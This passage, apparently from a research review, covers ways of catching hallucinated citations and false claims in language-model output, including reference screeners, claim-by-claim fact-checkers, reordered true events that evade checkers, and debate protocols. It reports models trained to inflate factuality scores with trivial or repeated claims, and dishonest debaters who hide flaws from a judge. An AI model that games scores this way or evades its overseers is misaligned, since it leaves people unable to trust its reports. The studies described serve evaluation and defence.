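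The simplest explanation is that reviewers seldom check references. Two of the NeurIPS references gave the author as "Firstname Lastname", and one of these ended with a note that the link was still "to be updated". Anyone who read these entries would have seen that they were wrong, whatever the surrounding text. The NeurIPS board says it told reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations, so either they didn't read these entries or they didn't report them. The urinary surgery paper also fits this explanation. Eighteen of its 30 references were fake, so a reviewer who looked up two at random would have had an 85% chance of finding at least one fake.

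Not checking a reference is different from looking for errors and missing them, as many peer reviewers did when experimenters planted methodological errors in papers for the *BMJ*. It is also different from being less watchful because the surrounding references are real. Sakai and colleagues write that fakes are often "disguised among otherwise proper citations", but they only counted the fakes and didn't test whether the proper citations made them harder to notice.

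Most affected papers have only one or two fake references, but this doesn't show that the true references around a fake make it harder to notice. Suppose every reviewer looks up two references at random and has no other way of noticing a fake. A reviewer would catch a paper with one fake among forty references 5% of the time, and a paper in which 60% of the references are fake about 85% of the time. The published papers would then contain mostly isolated fakes even if the true references had no effect on anyone's judgment.

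The real references listed alongside fabricated ones may not come from the model either. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which models asked for references invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of them, far more than the share in published papers. Newer models may invent fewer, but authors probably also discard some bad suggestions and add references they already know. A published reference list therefore mixes the work of people and software, so it is poor evidence of where a model places false claims when it writes alone.

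Researchers could separate these explanations by adapting the experiment on readers proposed at the start. They would show specialists fabricated references that passed review, either alone or in their original lists, with real references for comparison. Software would record which references the specialists looked up.

If specialists can't tell fabricated references from real ones even when they see each one alone, the fakes are plausible. If they can, but never look up the references in a list, the cause could be the length of the list or the real entries reassuring them. Replacing a few of the real entries with ones that have the placeholder author "Firstname Lastname" would help tell these causes apart. If people then look up the original fake more often, the real entries had been making them less suspicious.

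Conferences could use their own records to estimate how often reviewers catch fabricated references. In 2026, ACL reviewers identified many non-existent references, and the organisers rejected the submissions that contained them. The organisers then ran an automatic check on the final versions of accepted papers, had senior committee members review what it flagged, and found over 100 more papers with fake references. Their statement doesn't include the number of papers the reviewers had caught, so we can't calculate a detection rate.

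If organisers screened every submission before review without telling reviewers the results, they could compare the share of fake references that reviewers reported in lists with one fake and in lists with several. The comparison would be imperfect, because a paper with many fakes probably has other faults that make reviewers suspicious. Letting reviewers work on papers that the organisers already knew to be faulty would also be an ethical problem.

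### What automatic screening changes

A program looks up every reference whether or not the others seem sound, so a fake gets checked no matter how many real entries surround it. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of one scan at about four cents a paper, which would come to less than $900 for all 21,575 submissions to NeurIPS 2025.

Some institutions have started to act on such checks. ACL rejected the 100 or so accepted papers and later required them to go through the normal resubmission process. ICLR, another AI conference, hired GPTZero to check submissions during review. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) cites a Nature report that researchers who use hallucinated references face a ban from arXiv. ArXiv moderators already reject papers with fake references at a higher rate than other papers, though usually for other reasons. Zhao and colleagues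 estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references still get through moderation.

The programs' weakness is false alarms. Badalova and Mayr tested five programs on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked each reference by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong details and invented works.

| Program | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
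|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

At the rates RefChecker showed in a small test, a list with one fake and 39 real references would produce about twenty false alarms. Russinovich and colleagues can't have counted every warning in their audit, since they report hallucination rates usually below 1% of references. But the test shows why a person has to confirm each flagged reference before a conference rejects a paper. A third of the references in the test had problems, far more than in most papers.

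Legal citations are harder to screen. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 short excerpts and had five models look for them. GPT-5, working as a multi-step agent, caught 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines that rate with the share of its flags that were right, was 55%, which implies that only about four in ten flags were right. Many court decisions are available only in commercial databases, which puts the programs and people without subscriptions at a disadvantage.

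If conferences screen out references to works that don't exist, the remaining fakes will more often be ones like İlter's, with a real identifier attached to false details. Some invented works even have entries in Google Scholar because other papers cite them, and such an entry could cause a program to accept the work as real.

Zhao and colleagues think invented works are less common than real papers cited for claims they don't contain. A program that only looks up titles would pass every miscited paper. To catch them, a checker has to find the cited paper, read it and compare it with the sentence it is supposed to support.

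## Checking answers claim by claim

Checking a whole answer means comparing every claim with evidence, including claims that have no citation. Zhao and colleagues consider false statements in ordinary prose much harder to detect than non-existent references. Since 2023, researchers have built programs that try to check whole answers one claim at a time.

### From sentences to verdicts

According to the last sentence of the penicillin answer, three men shared the Nobel Prize in 1944. To check this, a language model first splits the sentence into claims, such as "Fleming shared the prize" and "it came in 1944". It rewrites each claim to make sense alone, so the second becomes "Fleming, Florey and Chain received the Nobel Prize in 1944". A search then finds passages about the prize, and a model judges whether they support each claim. The program combines the verdicts, usually into a factual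 precision score for the whole answer.

Sewon Min and colleagues set the pattern for checking answers claim by claim in 2023 with FActScore, which checked biographies against Wikipedia. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes several of its successors. SAFE, from 2024, searches the web separately for each fact. VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only verifiable claims, which leaves out opinions and advice.

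Later systems mostly try to make checking more efficient. Vazhentsev and colleagues note that retrieving evidence can add from a few hundred milliseconds to several seconds per claim. At two seconds each, checking forty claims in turn would take 80 seconds. VeriFastScore, the faster version of VeriScore that Chen and colleagues used in training, extracts and judges all the claims in roughly one pass. FaStFact skips the search when the model is already confident about a claim. *EAVer* (2026) criticises fixed procedures for repeating nearly the same search for related claims, and trains a single agent to handle the whole process.

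### Equal scrutiny for every claim

Like a program that looks up references, one that judges each claim separately checks a false claim the same way whatever surrounds it. It checks "Fleming, Florey and Chain received the Nobel Prize in 1944" using only that claim and some passages about the prize. This removes two possible causes of missed errors, true surroundings and fatigue, so nobody needs to know which matters more. Faster systems that judge all the claims in one pass lose some of this protection, because the true claims could in principle affect the verdict on the false one.

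Checking every claim equally carefully still produces many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a program catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. On answers with 39 true claims and one false one, it would average about two false alarms and 0.9 correct flags per answer, so fewer than a third of its flags would be right. For half of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about 2.3% of true claims.

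*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested a program that checks each claim in an answer against European heart-disease guidelines and corrects the ones it rejects. Of the claims it rejected, only 45% to 51% were actually wrong. Two independent checkers also agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.505, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

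The paper nevertheless reports that the corrections worked. The first drafts contained 284 confirmed hallucinations, and only 32 final answers, or 1.7%, still had a genuine error. Experts judged that 95% of the claims the program accepted were clinically correct. These last two figures are hard to reconcile. If 5% of accepted claims were wrong, far more than 1.7% of answers should contain one, unless the experts' sample was unusual. The 1.7% probably leaves out errors the program never flagged, which are the ones a reader would most need to know about.

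### How true claims dilute a score

An average can hide false claims that the checker has found. If an answer makes ten claims and two are false, its factual precision is 80%. Adding thirty trivial true claims, such as "Fleming was a person" and "penicillin is a substance", raises its precision to 95% (38 of 40). The checker catches both errors in each version, but someone who sees only the score would think the second was much better.

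In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed that models can easily learn to exploit this. They trained two models to write biographies that were full of obvious facts or repeated the same easy facts in different words. They also developed a remedy, Core, which selects the claims worth checking before the program judges them.

Core first gives each claim a weight for how informative it is:

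> weight = −log(probability of the claim, given only facts that are true of almost any subject)

For a biography, those background facts might be that the person exists and is famous. In an invented example, "Fleming was a person" might have a probability of 0.99 and therefore a weight of 0.01. "Fleming was a scientist", at 0.1, would get 2.3, and "Fleming shared a Nobel Prize in 1945", at 0.001, would get 6.9. Core then picks the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another. For example, it keeps "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11" and drops "Michael Collins was a pilot", because the first claim implies the second and is more informative. It also drops claims that the background facts imply. The final score is the share of the remaining claims that the evidence supports.

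The table shows average FActScore results for the biographies.

| Who wrote the biographies | Score without Core | Score with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, writing normally | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to state the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to repeat itself | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to state the obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, trained to repeat itself | 35.4% | 5.4% |

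Without Core, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, scored far higher by stating the obvious than a much better model did with an ordinary biography. Jiang and colleagues also made about half of the supported claims in good biographies false, then added filler. Without Core, the altered biographies scored higher than the originals once they had enough filler, but this never happened with Core.

Core doesn't help against informative padding. If the thirty extra claims had covered Fleming's schooling, his war service and the dates of his papers, they would all have been distinct and surprising enough for Core to keep.

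| Answer | Factual precision | Precision with ideal Core selection | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten claims, two of them false | 80% | 80% | 2 |
| The same, plus thirty trivial true claims | 95% | 80% | 2 |
| The same, plus thirty informative true claims | 95% | 95% | 2 |

Only the last column stays the same in all three cases. A list of the false claims helps someone about to rely on the answer more than any average does.

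### Weighting claims by importance

Another option is to count some errors more than others. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions in a paragraph each, then falsify the most important fact in every answer. For example, it changed Apache to Sioux in its answer about Geronimo's tribe and left nearly everything else the same.

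They then had a model label each claim as vital, okay or less important to the question, and compared three scores. These are the results for questions with a single right answer, where a response contained about 22 claims, four of them vital.

| Score | Original answers | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all claims supported (FActScore) | 82.6% | 76.6% |
| Share of vital claims supported | 72.8% | 48.7% |
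| Answers with at least one unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 89.5% |

FActScore fell by only six points when the answer to the question was wrong. Checking for any unsupported vital claim detected the change much better, but it also flagged 45% of the original answers. Some of those answers must have contained real mistakes, but if most didn't, the score would be a poor way to find wrong answers. For example, if one answer in twenty had a wrong key fact and 45% of the rest were flagged by mistake, fewer than one flag in ten would point to a wrong key fact.

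Another weakness of importance scores is that they hide a wrong detail even more than a plain average does, though they help when the main point is wrong. The penicillin question was about how a mould became a medicine, so a model would probably label Fleming's discovery and the Oxford work vital, and the year of the prize less important. The answer would then score 100% on its vital claims despite the wrong year.

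Researchers have other ways to decide what is important. *MAD-Fact* (2025) has several strong models answer the same question and gives more weight to claims that more of them make. *Beyond Precision* (2026) also measures what an answer leaves out by comparing it with a weighted list of facts from reference sources. An account of penicillin without the Oxford team would lose points under that method.

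### Where the checkers fail

**Splitting.** Models are fairly reliable at splitting an answer into claims. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers examined 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one misrepresented the original text, but 13 (3.2%) made no sense without the surrounding sentences. At that rate, a checker can't properly judge about one claim in a forty-claim answer. *Mycelium* (2026) points out that the score depends on both how a program splits the answer and how it combines the verdicts, so a score of 95% from one program may not mean the same as 95% from another.

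**Missing evidence.** Many programs label claims only as supported or unsupported, so they don't separate false claims from claims without evidence. A program with a third verdict may hardly use it. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), people checked data-based articles with the help of an automatic checker, and researchers compared 79 verdicts with their own. The checker got 44 of its 45 verdicts right on straightforward claims that the data could settle. It got only 12 of 29 right on misleading claims, and most of its wrong verdicts there called the claim verified. The remaining five verdicts were all on one claim that nobody could verify, and the totals imply that the checker got none of them right. Participants got 15 of 29 right on the misleading claims, and the totals imply three of five on the unverifiable one.

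Some checkers give text a higher score when stock phrases make it sound faithful to its source. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six programs that compare a summary with its source document. They added phrases with no factual content, such as "the document discusses", to the summaries. In one example, which they picked because it was striking, adding a phrase raised the program MiniCheck's score for a claim that water has "structural memory" from 0.005 to 0.49 out of 1. On average, such phrases raised the scores of the vulnerable programs by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a real error did.

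GPT-4o mini, prompted to act as a judge, was mostly unaffected by these phrases, but it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the evidence. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it documents altered to contradict well-known facts, along with summaries that either followed the document or stated the real fact. It should have scored the summary that followed the document higher, but it did the reverse in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the documents were accurate. Relying on its own knowledge would help if the source were wrong, but it would hurt if the facts had changed since the model's training.

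**Single wrong details.** Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, studied an error much like the wrong Nobel year. They took articles from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei and replaced one name, number, date, unit or other word with a plausible wrong one. Models then had to mark the wrong words without searching for evidence. GPT-5.4 did best, with a precision of 78.7% and a recall of 38.8%. Precision here means the share of marked words that were really wrong, and recall is the share of wrong words that the model marked. Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score:

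> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For GPT-5.4 this gives 2 × 0.787 × 0.388 ÷ 1.175, or 52%. F1 is closer to the lower of the two figures, so a model can't get a high score by marking everything or by marking only the one word it is sure of. F1 alone doesn't show that most of GPT-5.4's marks were right but that it missed about three-fifths of the wrong words.

The model did worse on mistakes that the newspaper had really made, with an F1 score of 16.9% on 147 that Iwamoto and colleagues took from published corrections. Real mistakes had already got past the newspaper's editors, so they may be subtler than random replacements. The model also found planted errors more easily when the rest of the article contradicted them than when it needed outside knowledge. Finding a wrong year in a short history of penicillin takes outside knowledge, and a search would probably help a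 great deal. These results are therefore better evidence about asking a model to reread a text than about claim-by-claim checking with evidence.

A detector in *SHAM-Bench* (2026) did much better on errors in several kinds of task. It marked at least part of 74.9% of the passages that people had labelled as false (7,542 of 10,066). GPT-5.4 reviewed the passages it missed entirely and attributed 64% of them to labelling mistakes. If that is right and the other labels are correct, the detector found about 89% of the real errors. But GPT-5.4 may miss the same kinds of error as the detector, so people would need to recheck a sample of the disputed labels before relying on the higher figure.

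### True statements in a false order

A checker that judges every claim correctly can still pass a misleading text. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test called MontageLie from texts that keep the events of a true story but change their order. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. If the text puts the outing with John first, it seems to have provoked the violence, and the reader blames Amy.

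They started with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o mini split each summary into events, and a program shuffled them. The model then wrote a new text one event at a time, treating each event as if it followed the last. The difficulty depended on how many pairs of events had changed places:

> degree of shuffling = pairs of events in the wrong order ÷ all pairs of events

At the easiest level, 80% to 90% of the pairs of events were in the wrong order, and at the hardest only 5% to 15% were. A story of penicillin with five events has ten pairs. Moving the Nobel Prize to just before the treatment of the first patient, Albert Alexander, would reverse one pair, or 10%. When people checked 200 of the shuffled texts, at least 96% at every level had a different meaning from the original and at least 98% kept the original events intact.

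Zheng, Lapata and Pan then tested whether checkers gave the true summaries higher scores than the shuffled ones. They measured this with the AUC, given here as a percentage, so random guessing scores 50%.

| Checker | Easiest level | Hardest level | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, judging separate facts | 50.9% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| AlignScore, judging separate sentences | 56.5% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
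| GPT-4o mini, judging the whole text | 68.8% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| DoveScore | 69.1% | 57.9% | 65.3% |

FActScore did no better than guessing, as expected, because it discards the order of the facts before judging them. It used GPT-4o mini for its verdicts, and when the same model read the whole text instead, the average rose by nearly 14 points.

DoveScore is the researchers' own remedy. It separates events from descriptions, which have no order, checks both against the source, and then lowers the score for events in the wrong order:

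> score = share of claims that are events × events supported × order score + share that are descriptions × descriptions supported

The order score is 1 minus the degree of shuffling among the supported events. If a text has eight events and two descriptions, all supported, but 40% of the event pairs are in the wrong order, it scores 0.8 × 1 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68. Its FActScore would be 1. In practice, DoveScore was only about one point better on average than asking GPT-4o mini to judge the whole text, and slightly worse at the hardest level. Its average of 65% is also too low to rely on.

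The models in this test were all small or are now old, so current ones may notice more. The test also had no human readers, so it doesn't show how many people the shuffled stories would mislead. With any model, though, splitting a text into separate claims keeps the context of a false claim from swaying the checker, but it also discards context that is itself misleading. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, found the same weakness in model agents, which often accepted rumours after reading true statements arranged to suggest them.

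### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Claim-by-claim checking also assumes that someone can judge each claim. Research on AI debate has found cases where this assumption fails. In a debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who couldn't answer it alone. The hope is that a false conclusion must depend on a false step, so the honest debater can point to that step and the judge needs to check only that.

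The obfuscated-arguments problem arises when a dishonest debater makes an argument so long and intricate that neither debater can find the flaw. Suppose one of the argument's 200 steps is wrong and nobody can tell which. Any given step is 99.5% likely to be sound, and a judge who examines one will almost always find it convincing. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but can only say that something must be wrong somewhere, which sounds to the judge just like a weak objection to a good argument.

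*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial solution. One model, the prover, breaks the problem into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each part is right, without having to identify the faulty one. Small doubts about many steps can then add up to serious doubt about the conclusion. The paper proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover using about as much computation as its opponent. An honest prover can always win too, but only with a stable argument, roughly one where small errors in the estimates don't overturn the conclusion. Some correct arguments can't be broken down in a stable way, and the procedure rejects them. These are mathematical results about idealised debaters, so they don't show how well the method would work with real models and judges.

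The problem matters little for the Nobel date, which anyone can look up. It matters more for a long calculation or a safety argument about a large program, where checking a single step may take an expert a day.

### Showing the results to readers

Even a mediocre checker could help readers a lot if they looked up the claims it flagged. The imaginary program with 90% detection flags about three claims in a forty-claim answer. Looking up those three would uncover the error about 90% of the time, compared with 7.5% for three claims chosen at random. Experiments on whether people use such help this way have had discouraging results.

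In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had an explanation written by a language model. The rates below are calculated from the paper's reported accuracy and acceptance figures, assuming that exactly 30% of the facts were wrong.

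| Help provided | Wrong facts rejected | Right facts rejected | Time per correct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 9% | 46 seconds |
| Three paragraphs | 81% | 16% | 33 seconds |
| AI explanation | 41% | 2% | 25 seconds |

Readers given three paragraphs were about as good at telling true claims from false ones as readers given the whole article, and they were faster. Readers given an AI explanation missed most of the false claims. Overall accuracy didn't differ reliably between the groups (86%, 83% and 81%), so it obscured these misses, as it tends to when most claims are true.

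The explanations may have been unusually misleading, because Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each fact but had instructed that AI to justify it. An AI that actually checked the facts might do much better. Nahar and colleagues tested search results, which resemble the three paragraphs more than the explanations, and found that they also made people more doubtful of false answers.

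Highlighting can have a similar effect to the explanations. *HoT* (2025) describes how to get models to mark the facts from a question that they use in their reasoning. In a test with 63 students, half of the answers were wrong. The highlights cut the average time per answer from 62 to 47 seconds, but they also lowered the share of wrong answers that students rejected from 72% to 55%. The share of right answers they rejected fell from 21% to 16%, which could be chance. On these figures, highlights raise students' overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time, and any gain comes entirely from accepting more right answers.

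Marking the parts that a model is unsure of seems more promising than these highlights, which showed where the model had found its facts. An early experiment supported this idea. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people used a model to compare products. On the task where the model's information was least reliable, 26% chose correctly with no highlighting, 53% with low-confidence information highlighted, and 58% with both low- and high-confidence information highlighted.

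*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a later experiment. Marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often but did not help them detect its errors. Marking uncertainty in the relations between parts of an answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the marks instead. The earlier experiment may have had better results because its marks fell on the information that was wrong.

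Uncertainty marks fail when a model is confidently wrong. One way to estimate uncertainty is to generate several answers and see whether they agree, but a model that wrongly gives 1944 every time will appear certain. *SpanUQ* (2026) warns that readers may also assume someone has checked the unmarked text. If they do, marking most of the errors could make readers more likely to miss the rest. Researchers could test this by planting two errors in a long answer, marking only one, and checking whether readers notice the other less often than readers who see no marks.
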